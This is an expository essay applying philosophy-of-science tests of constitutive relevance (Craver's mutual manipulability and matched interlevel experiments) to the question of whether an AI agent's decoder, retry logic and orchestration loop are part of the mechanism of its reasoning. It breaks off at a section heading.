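# Is an AI agent's control code part of the mechanism of its reasoning? Tests of constitutive relevance from the philosophy of science

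## The question and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in many steps by calling a language model. The model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Ordinary software around the network picks each word from those the network rates as likely, runs tools, checks results and decides when the work is over. Philosophers of science, beginning with Carl Craver in 2007, have developed tests for whether something is a working part of a mechanism or only a condition the mechanism needs, with brains and cells in mind. For an agent, the question is whether the surrounding software is part of the mechanism that produces the agent's reasoning, or whether the network alone makes up that mechanism.

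### One agent and one problem

Suppose an agent has to find the smallest positive whole number divisible by every number from 1 to 10. The developers' software puts the problem into a prompt, along with fixed instructions and a description of the agent's one tool, a Python interpreter. It then splits the prompt into tokens, the words and word fragments that the network handles as units, and sends them through the network once.

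A single pass through the network yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far ends in "multiply together the", and the network gives 0.62 to "primes", 0.21 to "highest" and the remaining 0.17 to all other tokens combined. The network's part of the step ends there, and a separate piece of code, the decoder, uses the probabilities to choose one token. A decoder that always takes the most likely token picks "primes". One that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities picks "highest" about one time in five, and the text may then continue as "highest power of each prime", which is the right method here. The software adds the chosen token to the text and sends the longer text through the network to get probabilities for the next token.

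Here the decoder picks "primes". Dozens of tokens later, the text contains a short Python program in the format that marks a tool call. The network cannot run the program, so the orchestration loop does. This loop is the code that repeatedly builds the network's input, reads its output, runs tools and decides whether to go on. It adds the program's result, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, to the text. After a few more passes, the network outputs 210 as the answer. The loop then runs a check that divides 210 by each number from 1 to 10, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder. The retry logic, which is code that detects a failed attempt and starts another, adds a line about the failure and calls the network again. The second attempt gives 8 × 9 × 5 × 7 = 2,520, which passes the check, and the loop stops.

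A model's reasoning trace is the tokens it produces between receiving a problem and giving its answer. In this run, the trace depended a good deal on code. If the code had allowed only one attempt, the agent would have reported 210, even though the network would have been the same. The check tests only divisibility, so 3,628,800, the product of all ten numbers, would also have passed.

### Weights and code

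The network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training and stay fixed while the agent works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the weights as long-term knowledge, which only further training can change, and the context window (the text the network receives at each pass) as working memory. The failed attempt at 210 therefore did not change the network. It could influence the second attempt only as text, and the software selected which text to keep.

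An agent's control code consists of the decoder, the retry logic and the orchestration loop, all written by programmers. Engineers more often use a wider term, "harness", for everything built around the network, including prompts and tools, but they do not quite agree on what it includes. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts the sampling strategy, a decoder setting, as part of the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight functional components. They put stopping under orchestration, checks under verification and retries under the execution runtime, but they do not list the decoder as a separate component. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines a harness as having a loop, a tool interface, context management and at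 least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Retry logic is optional under that definition.

Research on the internal workings of neural networks suggests a clearer boundary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes model-level explanations as accounts of the network in isolation that explain why it produces the output distribution it does. If the network ends at that distribution, the decoder is just outside it.

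*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent into a predictive core (the network), an orchestration layer and tools, and names the boundary around the core after Descartes' division of mind and body. Only text and text-like formats, such as function calls, cross that boundary. The control variables are on the software's side: permissions, stopping criteria, retry policies, tool descriptions, guardrails, and the format in which stored memory returns to the prompt. The network can use information about any of these only if the software includes it in the text. In the example above, the limit on attempts affects the run even if the prompt leaves it out, but the network then has no information about whether a third attempt is available.

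The paper uses "Cartesian" as an architectural description, "not a claim about minds or metaphysics". It notes that memory and action selection, which many people regard as central to cognition, sit outside the learned part of such agents, but it does not address whether that makes the software part of the agent's reasoning. It also expects the boundary between the learned part and the software to move. Training on long sequences of tool use can teach a network when to stop and how to recover from an error, so a function that retry code performs in one agent, the weights may perform in another. A verdict on whether retry logic is part of an agent's reasoning therefore has to name the agent.

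### Mechanisms, components and conditions

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take a mechanism to be a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. They treat the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output. Their running example is a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. On their account, there are mechanisms for the things the worm does, but no mechanism of the worm as such.

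| Term | Meaning | In a toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | What a mechanism does, from given input conditions to given output conditions | Bread in the slot and a pressed lever lead to toast that pops up |
| Mechanism | Entities and activities whose organisation makes them together responsible for a phenomenon | Wires, timer, latch and spring, working together |
| Component | A part of the mechanism that is constitutively relevant to its phenomenon | The heating wires; the timer |
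| Outside cause | Something earlier that brings the process about, or explains why the mechanism exists | The hand on the lever; the factory |
| Background condition | Something the phenomenon needs but that is not a component | Gravity, and a counter to stand on |
| Standing condition | A stable factor that affects the output but does not change with the input | The browning dial, left at 4 for every slice |

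Constitutive relevance is the relation between a phenomenon and the parts and activities that make up its mechanism. Something can be inside a system without being part of the mechanism for a given phenomenon. Krickel points out in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that a mouse's stomach goes on digesting while the mouse swims through a maze, yet digestion is not a component of the mouse's navigation. Standing conditions are harder to classify, and philosophers dispute whether they can be components at all.

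Causes and components need separate treatment. Following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, Craver and his co-authors distinguish explaining an event by its earlier causes from explaining it by what it consists of. They add that a component cannot cause the process it belongs to, since a cause and its effect must be distinct events. A toaster's glowing wires cause the bread to turn brown, but they do not cause the toasting, because their heating is part of it.

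Under this division, training is a cause of the answer 2,520, because without it the network would have had different weights. But training ended before the problem arrived, so it is not part of the process that leads from the problem to the answer. Control code is harder to classify because it runs during that process.

The question is whether the code is part of what produces the reasoning or only something the reasoning needs, as a toaster needs a counter to stand on. People usually attribute the reasoning to the model. Gertler and colleagues find that the literature repeatedly describes the model as supplying the reasoning and the harness as supplying tools and constraints, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) likewise assigns judgment to the model. Both works describe a division of labour, but neither derives it from a test of what belongs to the mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models*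 points the other way, suggesting that a capacity the bare model lacks may arise in the whole system. In its example, adding steps for explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, into reasonable play.

A component of a mechanism has to contribute to the phenomenon, but it need not perform the whole phenomenon itself. The timer in a toaster gives off no heat, yet hardly anyone would deny that it is a component of the mechanism for toasting. Similarly, the fact that code does not think is not enough to exclude it from the mechanism of an agent's reasoning. The answer may also differ from one phenomenon to another, since the next token, the whole trace and the checked answer are different outputs.

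### Why influence does not settle it

Control code affects what agents do. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, holds that the code around the model increasingly determines how an agent behaves and what mistakes it makes. Gertler and colleagues collect supporting figures. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, but that is one task versus six out of 50, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. A better-controlled comparison used the same model and the same 169 tasks but changed a package of harness settings, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Each comparison changed a whole harness or several settings at once, so we can't tell from them how much a particular component, such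 as a decoder or a retry rule, contributed.

Even a perfectly isolated effect would not settle whether the control code is part of the mechanism of an agent's reasoning, because something can cause a process without being part of it. For example, nerve cells release a transmitter that makes a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use this distinction to argue against the extended mind, the thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's mind. They parody the thesis by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that defenders of the thesis show that an object interacts closely with a thinker and then conclude that the object is part of the thinking, a step they call the coupling-constitution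 fallacy.

Influence in both directions is not enough to show that one thing is a component of another. Krickel gives the example of tiredness and sleep. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is a component of the other. An agent's orchestration loop and network also influence each other, since the loop builds the network's input and the network's output determines what the loop does next. This mutual influence alone does not establish whether they form one mechanism or two interacting systems.

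Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, faced this gap when testing a working agent. They fixed the time the agent could spend on memory in each turn and varied only how fast a memory store answered. With a store inside the agent's own process, the agent repeated none of 12 actions needlessly. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, it repeated 7.2 on average, because no lookup could finish in the time allowed. The result is good evidence that access to the store causes better behaviour. Khan and Lipizzi also want to call a fast store a constitutive part of the agent's working memory, but they concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of coupling can establish that. They rest the claim on a further premise, that the store fills the same functional role as the context window, which researchers already call working memory. On their view, speed only makes the store eligible, and it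 becomes working memory when the loop routinely consults it. Their argument treats the loop as what connects the agent to the store and doesn't address whether the loop is itself a component.

Clark disputes the charge of fallacy in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and *The coupling-constitution fallacy* (Lassiter and Kagan 2013) argues that it fails. For control code, we need only the narrow logical point that influencing something does not entail being part of it. The muscle example supports this point whether or not the notebook counts as part of the mind.

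Adams and Aizawa's own remedy is harder to apply to AI agents. They want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and propose that such a process must involve content that does not derive from social convention. They admit that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of this kind, and many of their opponents reject the proposal. Krickel describes the resulting debate as a dead end. She credits the philosopher David Kaplan with avoiding it by starting from a performance that everyone accepts as cognitive and asking what constitutes it. To answer that question, he chose Craver's mutual manipulability test, which checks whether changing the part changes the whole and vice versa.

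As of October 2026, no published work appears to have applied that test or its later revision to an agent's control code. The nearest proposals concern other boundaries. In *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, Biempica (2026) proposes using mutual manipulability to decide when an AI system becomes part of its user's cognition. Zhao (2026) also writes about users in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, while Mainen (2026) argues in *The Library Theorem* that an indexed file system partly constitutes the reasoning capacity of the model that uses it. Any verdict on a decoder or a retry rule therefore extends criteria that Craver and his colleagues developed for worms and neurons, and does so without their endorsement.

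## Craver's mutual manipulability test and its revision

Craver set out his test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about what makes explanations in neuroscience good or bad. He modelled it on the experiments neuroscientists use to test whether something belongs to a mechanism. They either damage or stimulate a part of the brain and observe what the animal does, or record from that part while the animal performs a task. Under his criterion, mutual manipulability (MM), a part is a component if both kinds of experiment succeed.

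### The 2007 criterion

MM uses four symbols. S is a whole system, such as the roundworm that backs up when something touches its head, and ψ (psi) is what the system does. X is a candidate component, such as one of the worm's nerve cells, and φ (phi) is what the candidate does. As Craver and colleagues restate MM, three conditions are together enough to establish that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing:

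- Parthood: X is a part of S.
- CR1, the bottom-up condition: if an ideal intervention gives φ the value φ₁, then ψ has the value f(φ₁).
- CR2, the top-down condition: if an ideal intervention gives ψ the value ψ₁, then φ has the value g(ψ₁).

The functions f and g express that the whole varies with the part and the part with the whole. Both changes must occur under the conditions the explanation covers. For example, freezing a worm changes nearly everything it does, but this doesn't help explain how it backs up at room temperature.

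Each test excludes some things that the other would include. A toaster's crumb tray warms up whenever the toaster runs, so it passes the top-down test, but it fails the bottom-up test because cooling it has no effect on the toast. Bending the casing inwards can jam the bread carriage, so the casing passes the bottom-up test, but it fails the top-down test because pressing the lever does not bend it.

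The term "ideal intervention" comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In his theory, X causes Y if someone could change Y by changing X, provided the change to X is clean enough to rule out other explanations. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), quote his four requirements for an intervention I on X with respect to Y. In plain words:

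1. I causes X to take its new value.
2. I overrides the other causes of X, so that they no longer affect it.
3. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is not correlated with any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

Suppose we want to know whether a toaster's timer affects how brown the bread gets. Stopping the timer by pulling the plug breaks requirement 3, because pulling the plug also cools the wires directly. Stopping it only on days when the bread is thick breaks requirement 4, because thickness also affects browning. The incoherence objection to MM depends on requirement 3.

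### What MM rules out

Craver also gave a condition for irrelevance. X's φ-ing is irrelevant to S's ψ-ing if intervening on the part cannot change the whole and intervening on the whole cannot change the part. Craver and colleagues point out that if only one direction fails, the conditions for relevance and irrelevance leave the matter undecided.

Craver's best-known example of a non-component is the change in brain blood flow that occurs when people perform a mental task, which MRI researchers use to see which regions are active. He argues that this change is not part of the mechanism for the task because preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent people from performing it. So the top-down experiment succeeds and the bottom-up experiment fails. This is one of the undecided cases, yet Craver excludes blood flow anyway.

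| Changing the part changes the whole | Changing the whole changes the part | Craver's two stated conditions | MM read as necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Component | Component |
| Yes | No | Undecided | Not a component |
| No | Yes (blood flow) | Undecided | Not a component |
| No | No | Not a component | Not a component |

Philosophers still disagree about whether Craver meant MM as a necessary condition, one that every component has to satisfy. Baumgartner and Gebharter think he did. They read his condition for irrelevance as excluding any part that is not mutually manipulable with the whole, which gives a complete definition when combined with his condition for relevance. Craver and colleagues reply that the condition excludes a part only when neither direction succeeds (the last row of the table), not whenever at least one direction fails (three rows). They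 add that the book repeatedly calls MM sufficient, states it with "if" and never with "only if", and describes counterexamples to its being necessary.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, concede that some passages present MM as merely sufficient, but they argue from how Craver uses it that it is more than that. He wants good explanations to describe all and only the relevant components, and a merely sufficient condition can't exclude anything. They also note that his irrelevance condition already implies a weak necessary condition, since every component has to pass in at least one direction.

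The wording better supports Craver and colleagues' reading. The blood-flow verdict is harder to reconcile with that reading, because excluding blood flow requires the further premise that every component must pass the bottom-up test. Craver and colleagues now reject that premise, and their kidney example, below, shows why.

### The incoherence objection

A more serious complaint is that no experiment could ever satisfy CR2. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel sums up the charge as being that MM uses a theory of causation to spell out a relation that is supposed not to be causal.

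Baumgartner and Gebharter work the objection out for the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The argument needs two premises that most philosophers of mechanisms accept. One is that the whole cannot change unless the behaviour of some part changes, a relation philosophers call supervenience. The other is that wholes and their parts do not cause each other. The argument then runs as follows:

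1. Suppose the potassium release is a component of the folding. If MM is a necessary condition, there must be a possible ideal intervention on the folding that changes the potassium release.
2. Anything that changes the folding also changes the behaviour of at least one part. For the experiment to be of any use here, the potassium release has to be among the things that change.
3. The intervention therefore causes changes in both the folding and the potassium release. It could do so by way of the folding, by way of the potassium release, or by a separate route to each.
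4. Wholes and parts do not cause each other, so the intervention cannot reach one by way of the other. Only the separate routes remain.
5. An ideal intervention on the folding may affect the potassium release only through the folding. An intervention with a separate route to the potassium release is therefore not ideal.

Touching the leaf, the obvious way to make a mimosa fold, is thus a common cause of the folding and the potassium release. Critics call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it changes more than its intended target. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to mimosas, so it applies to every mechanism. MM therefore fails whether Craver meant it in 2007 as a necessary condition or only a sufficient one. If it is necessary, nothing is a component of anything, and if it is only sufficient, no part can ever meet it.

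Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), also argue that MM ties constitution to experiments that nobody could carry out even in principle. Romero, in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (2015), describes the problem as an inconsistency between Woodward's theory of causation, MM, and the claim that causation between levels is incoherent, but he argues that the inconsistency is only apparent.

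Craver and colleagues think the overlap between a whole and its parts is enough to create the difficulty, even without supervenience. They quote the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to speak its first half.

Bert Leuridan rejects the premise that constitution is not causal, and treats constitutive relevance as causation that runs in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this would block their argument. But it would also mean that every mechanism contains causal loops in which part and whole affect each other instantaneously, which most philosophers of mechanisms do not want to accept.

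Baumgartner and Gebharter instead look for a repair in the definition of an intervention. Woodward later relaxed his requirements so that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts. This makes top-down interventions possible, but mutual manipulability then counts as mutual causation, which again contradicts the premise that parts and wholes don't cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the rule that X causes Y only if it is possible to change X before Y changes. Parts and wholes change together, so the rule excludes causation between them.

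The repaired account is consistent, but its experiments provide weaker evidence of constitution. Every intervention on the whole is now a common cause of changes in the whole and in its parts, which would change together even if neither constituted the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose to keep searching for a cause that changes the whole without changing any of the candidate parts. If every search fails, constitution is the best explanation of the failure. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* presents the No De-Coupling theory, which defines constitution by the impossibility of such interventions.

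### From wholes to inputs and outputs

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on a philosophy blog, replies to the objection that scientists carry out mutual manipulations all the time, so an argument that they can't must be wrong somewhere. To explain the mistake, the post starts from the fact that a part also has causal relations with the other parts of the same whole. We can also find the mistake by looking at what scientists do. An experimenter who wants a worm to back up taps it on the head. The tap is the input to the process, a separate event that comes before the backing up.

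*Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (Harinen 2014) builds its account on this, treating the phenomenon as a causal relation between an input and an output. A test for a component therefore involves three variables: the input, the candidate part and the output. The top-down experiment changes the input and checks the part. The bottom-up experiment changes the part and checks the output. A part that passes both tests lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen also adopts a relaxed definition of an ideal intervention, much like Woodward's later one, and accepts that some relations between levels of a mechanism are then causal.

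Craver and colleagues adopt the three-variable structure from Harinen and from Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, but they still deny that there is causation between levels. They write ψin for the input and ψout for the output, and hold that neither is at a higher or lower level than the mechanism, because both lie outside the process. The tap causes the neuron to fire in the ordinary way that one event causes a later one. What stands at the higher level is the whole process from tap to retreat, and no experimenter intervenes on that. Baumgartner and Gebharter had considered three ways for an intervention to reach both whole and part, and Craver and colleagues add a fourth:

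intervention → ψin → … → X's φ-ing → … → ψout

No step in this chain violates Woodward's requirements. Craver had partly anticipated the idea in 2007, when he wrote that one intervenes on a system's behavior by setting up the conditions under which that behavior regularly occurs.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object to the revision, pointing out that tapping the worm changes the input but not the phenomenon. To change the phenomenon, an experimenter would have to alter how the output depends on the input, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain. Every experiment in the revised scheme therefore tests an ordinary causal relation, and constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. Baumgartner and Casini think this abandons a main aim of MM, which was to establish constitution as a relation different from causation. This is a fair criticism given the aims of Craver's 2007 book.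 It matters less if the question is only whether a decoder belongs to a mechanism, as long as lying on the path from input to output is a good sign of being a component.

Craver and colleagues think that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, not just that betweenness is a sign of it. In their view, a component is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when its activity lies on the causal process that leads from the phenomenon's input to its output. Baumgartner and Casini find three possible meanings in this thesis and object to each.

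The notion itself is older. In 1956 Hans Reichenbach defined it by probabilities. Event B lies between A and C if C is likelier given B than given A, and if A makes no further difference to the probability of C once B has happened:

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

Wesley Salmon objected that a football can go into the goal off the referee's head. The deflection is part of the process that led to the goal, even though it made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process in which the input helps produce the part's activity and this activity helps produce the output. A step can then belong to a mechanism even if it made the result less likely.

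Their account covers particular events, such as one worm's retreat from one tap, and they leave types of event for later work. Applied to software, it supports a conclusion about a particular run of an agent, but a general claim about decoders or retry rules needs further argument.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues call the revised criterion matched interlevel experiments, or MIE. It consists of three experimental results and a requirement that links them. They illustrate the logic of the experiments with ALML, one of the neurons that sense a touch on the worm's head, but report no new measurements. The signal travels from ALML through other neurons to the muscles that move the worm backwards.

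CR1i is the inhibitory half of the old bottom-up condition. The experimenter sets up the input while preventing or reducing the part's activity, to test whether the part is needed for the input to produce the output. If the output changes or fails to occur, that is evidence that the part is relevant. For the worm, this means disabling ALML, tapping the head and finding that the worm does not back up.

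In the excitatory half, CR1e, the experimenter stimulates the part directly to see whether its activity can drive the output. For example, a small artificial current makes ALML fire, and the worm backs up. The condition does not include the input.

CR2* replaces the old top-down condition. The experimenter sets up the input, lets the process run to its output, and records what the part does in between. For example, ALML fires when the experimenter taps the worm's head and the worm backs up. Craver and colleagues reject the label "merely correlational", which neuroscientists often give such experiments, because the experimenter causes the input and can test whether it drives the part.

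If every variable is either on or off, the three results are easy to write down:

| Experiment | Experimenter sets | Required finding |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i | Input on, part off | Output off |
| CR1e | Part on | Output on |
| CR2* | Input on | Part on, in a run where the output is on |

Most real variables have more than two values. For these, Craver and colleagues refer to Judea Pearl's work on causal mediation, which concerns how much of an input's effect on an output passes through an intermediate variable. It is enough that some of the effect passes through the part.

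A blood-flow change that accompanies a task would pass CR2* but fail both bottom-up experiments, so it would not be established as part of the mechanism. The same is true of a neuron that makes the worm back up from a bad smell but does nothing when something touches its head, which might pass CR1e but would fail CR2*.

The revision drops the parthood condition. Craver and colleagues regard it as redundant, because if S is the collection of everything involved in the process, saying that a component is part of S adds no information. They do not discuss software, but the change removes an obstacle to applying the test there. Under MM, someone testing a decoder would first have to say whether S is the network or the whole agent, and that choice would largely decide the verdict. Under MIE, the tester has to specify an input and an output instead.

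### Why the experiments have to match

The fourth condition, Matching, is that the bottom-up experiments must produce or suppress the same kind of activity as the top-down experiment detects in the part. The ranges of values must also overlap.

Without this rule, the same word can be used for two different activities. Suppose a tap on a worm's head makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts. In another experiment, someone stimulates the same neuron with a steady 80 impulses per second, and the worm turns. Researchers may describe the neuron as "activated" in both cases, even though it fired in bursts in the first and received a continuous signal in the second. The experiments therefore do not show that the tap has its effect through the bursts.

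Craver and colleagues illustrate a mismatch of amounts with excitotoxicity, the damage that overstimulation does to nerve cells. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and driving ALML to fire very much faster can kill it. But no amount of brushing with a hair will kill the cell, because brushing doesn't raise the firing rate into the lethal range.

An experimenter would hardly need a special rule in that example, because brushing never leads to the dead cell. Matching is more useful when the input does lead to the output, but by another route. Suppose a neuron fires five times a second at rest and six times a second after a tap, but the tap makes the worm back up through a different neuron. Suppose also that the worm cannot move at all if the first neuron's rate falls below three, and that forcing the rate up to fifty makes it back up. Destroying the neuron then abolishes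 the response, overdriving it produces the response, and a tap changes its rate. All three experiments succeed, although the increase from five to six contributes nothing to the response. Matching reveals the mistake, because the bottom-up experiments set the rate to zero and fifty, and the tap never brought it near either value.

Deleting a part is a common form of CR1i, and it is often a much larger change than any the part undergoes in normal operation. The same risk arises with software, where removing a whole module is easier than altering one of its actions. Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague. They have no general account of when two ranges overlap enough, or of when two activities are of the same kind, so a tester has to argue for the match in each case.

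Baumgartner and Casini doubt that the condition achieves its purpose. If betweenness only means lying on a causal path, they argue, CR2* together with either of the bottom-up experiments already establishes it, and Matching is superfluous. If betweenness means that influence actually travels from the input through the part to the output, Matching is too weak. They construct a case with a background variable that has three settings. The input affects the part in the third setting, and the part affects the output in the other two. If a tester happened to run CR1i in the first setting, CR1e in the second and CR2* in the third, all three experiments would succeed with matching values, even though no influence travels through the part from input to output in any setting.

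The example reveals a gap in the claim that the four conditions suffice. In practice, researchers can block it by keeping the background the same in all the experiments. This is hard to guarantee for a living animal, but a programmer can come much closer by fixing the prompt, the settings and the source of random numbers.

### What a failed test leaves open

Craver and colleagues offer MIE only as a sufficient condition. A part that satisfies all four conditions is a component, but a part that fails one of them may still be a component. In one of their examples, a person's two kidneys normally work together to regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, but either can do so alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless the body is under heavy strain. CR1i therefore fails for each kidney, but it would be absurd to conclude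 that neither belongs to the mechanism.

Baumgartner and Casini answer that a standard causal test handles this case easily. The experimenter blocks the route through one kidney and checks whether the input still affects the output. If it does, the other kidney carries some of the influence. This advice is sound, and Craver and colleagues can accept it, since they hold that components can be identified in many ways besides MIE, including by the order of events, the physical layout of the parts and statistical patterns. But the kidney case shows that a failed CR1i is only weak evidence that a part is not a component until the experimenter has checked for a backup.

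Stable structures can fail CR2* for a different reason. The bearing shell that holds a bicycle's pedal axle in place does not change when someone pedals, so it shows no activity that CR2* could pick up. Craver and colleagues still count the shell as a component, but whether they are entitled to is disputed.

Baumgartner and Casini's other main complaint is that MIE is one-sided. It cannot exclude anything from a mechanism, so it cannot show that an explanation includes too much. MM, on their reading, could exclude blood-flow changes from the mechanism for a mental task. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, agrees that the original criterion requires the impossible, so returning to it is not an attractive way to recover a test for exclusion. Passing the test is therefore informative about control code, but a failure needs further investigation. A retry rule that fails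 CR1i might be irrelevant to the output, or another part of the software might have taken over its function.

### A checklist

Before running any experiment, a tester has to state the input, the output and the activity of the candidate part, and then hold everything else constant across experiments. The last column below lists what to check before treating a failure as evidence against the part.

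| Condition | What to do | What has to happen | If it fails, check for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1i | Set up the input while preventing or reducing the part's activity | The output changes or does not occur | A backup that took over |
| CR1e | Produce the part's activity directly | The output occurs | A part that is needed but has no activity to stimulate |
| CR2* | Set up the input, let the process reach its output, and record the part | The part's activity occurs on the way | A stable part that stays the same throughout |
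| Matching | Compare the part's activity across the three experiments | It is of the same kind, and the ranges of values overlap | An intervention far outside the normal range, which a milder one could replace |

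## Choosing what the mechanism is supposed to produce

The spring in a toaster lifts the toast after the wires have browned it, so an explanation of how the bread turns brown can leave the spring out. But an explanation of how bread in the slot becomes toast within reach has to include it. A part's constitutive relevance always depends on which phenomenon the mechanism is supposed to produce, and "the agent's reasoning" could refer to at least three phenomena.

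### Three things an agent does

The agent that looked for the smallest number divisible by every number from 1 to 10 computed many next-token distributions, wrote two reasoning traces and completed one task.

| Phenomenon | Input | Output | What lies between | Control code that can be a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing one next-token distribution | The text in the context window | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | One pass through the network | None |
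| Producing a reasoning trace and answer | A prompt that contains the problem | The finished text of one attempt | Many passes, with a choice of token after each | The decoder; also the orchestration loop if the attempt includes tool calls |
| Completing a multi-step task | The user's request | The result that the user receives | Every attempt, tool call and check | The decoder, the retry logic and the orchestration loop |

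If the mechanism is supposed to produce a single probability distribution, the input might be the text ending in "multiply together the", and the output is the list of probabilities for the next token. The orchestration loop builds the prompt before the model's forward pass begins, so it is an outside cause. The decoder chooses a token only after the probabilities exist, so its choice is an effect. We can therefore rule out both as components without an experiment.

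Many decoders have a temperature setting, which exaggerates or evens out the differences between the probabilities before the software draws a token. The code that applies this setting is a candidate for being part of the mechanism only if we take the output to be the adjusted distribution from which the software draws, because the network produces its own distribution before that code runs.

A reasoning trace takes longer to produce, and the decoder's choice of "primes" happens during that process. The first attempt also contained a tool call, so the loop ran during it too. In an attempt without tools, the loop would run before and after the attempt. Retry logic is outside the process in both cases because it acts only after an attempt has ended. It becomes a candidate for part of the mechanism when the process extends from the user's problem to the answer the user receives, 2,520.

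Calling the code a candidate means only that it runs between the two end points. The computer's cooling fans do too, and distinguishing them from components requires further tests.

The three phenomena are nested, since a task can contain several traces and a trace contains many passes through the network. Someone can therefore consistently hold that control code has no part in how the network computes a distribution but does have a part in how the agent completes a task. Which of the three phenomena counts as "reasoning" depends partly on the problem. If the network can answer a question with one token, a single pass may include everything anyone would call reasoning. In the example, however, no single pass led from the problem to 2,520.

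### The choice that interpretability researchers have made

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by finding the causal mechanisms inside them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi include a choice of phenomenon in their definition of the field, because they count an explanation only if it is about the model. The explanation must also refer to real entities, trace causes step by step and be open to refutation.

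They contrast a language model with a language model system, which is software that contains a model as part of its control flow. Even a rule that always picks the most likely token turns a model into a system.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open whether mechanisms extend beyond the network. They call the field's focus on models a historical accident and see room for a new field that explains whole systems. They expect explanations of the model alone to fall short when the surrounding software contributes a lot, for example by running the model in a loop or combining the outputs of several models. A pattern inside the network might then only point to a process elsewhere in the system. They write, "Though models may think, only systems behave." Here they attribute thinking to the model, but they offer no test that would rule out a contribution from the code.

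Focusing on models excludes control code from the mechanism before any research begins. If researchers work out exactly how a network arrives at its probability for "primes", they will find no decoder in the mechanism, because they examined only the network. Their result is therefore not evidence about whether a decoder belongs to the mechanism that produces a trace. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, tests of what AI can do usually measure systems, so a good benchmark score may partly depend on the prompt, the tools or the code. People often cite both kinds of result as findings about "the model's reasoning", although they concern different phenomena.

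### Copying coloured blocks

Philosophers of mind have argued about how to choose a phenomenon in the debate over whether thinking can extend beyond the brain. In 2012, David Kaplan proposed taking examples that both sides accept as cognitive and testing whether they have components outside the brain. As Krickel describes it, everyone agrees that solving a maths problem, learning the piano and copying a pattern of coloured blocks involve cognition in a substantial way, and that walking and scratching one's nose do not.

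His block-copying example comes from an experiment that Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz published in 1995. The screen showed a model pattern, a supply of loose blocks and an empty workspace. People used a mouse to rebuild the pattern in the workspace as quickly and accurately as they could, while a tracker recorded where they looked.

Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, including Kaplan, restate this experiment in terms of inputs and outputs in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022). The inputs are the instructions, the starting arrangement of blocks and the signal to begin. The output is how well and how fast people copy the pattern. The eye movements happen between the inputs and the output.

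For most blocks, people looked at the model at least twice, once before picking the block up and again before putting it down. They apparently remembered only the colour after the first look and only the position after the second, since they would have needed only one look per block if they had memorised both together. They did this most often at the start, when the most blocks remained.

The researchers then told people to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They could still do the task, but took about three times as long. Poor vision probably doesn't explain the delay, because they could see the model well enough from the centre. Kaplan concluded that the eye movements belong to the mechanism, because the task changes the eye movements and stopping them changes performance.

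The evidence is incomplete by the standard of matched interlevel experiments (MIE). Recording the eyes during the task meets CR2*, and fixing the gaze meets CR1i. CR1e requires an experiment that produces the eye movements directly, and Gillett and colleagues describe none. Fixing the gaze also stops every eye movement, including those between the supply and the workspace, so the delay can't be attributed solely to the loss of the second look at the model.

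### Does the test assume its own answer?

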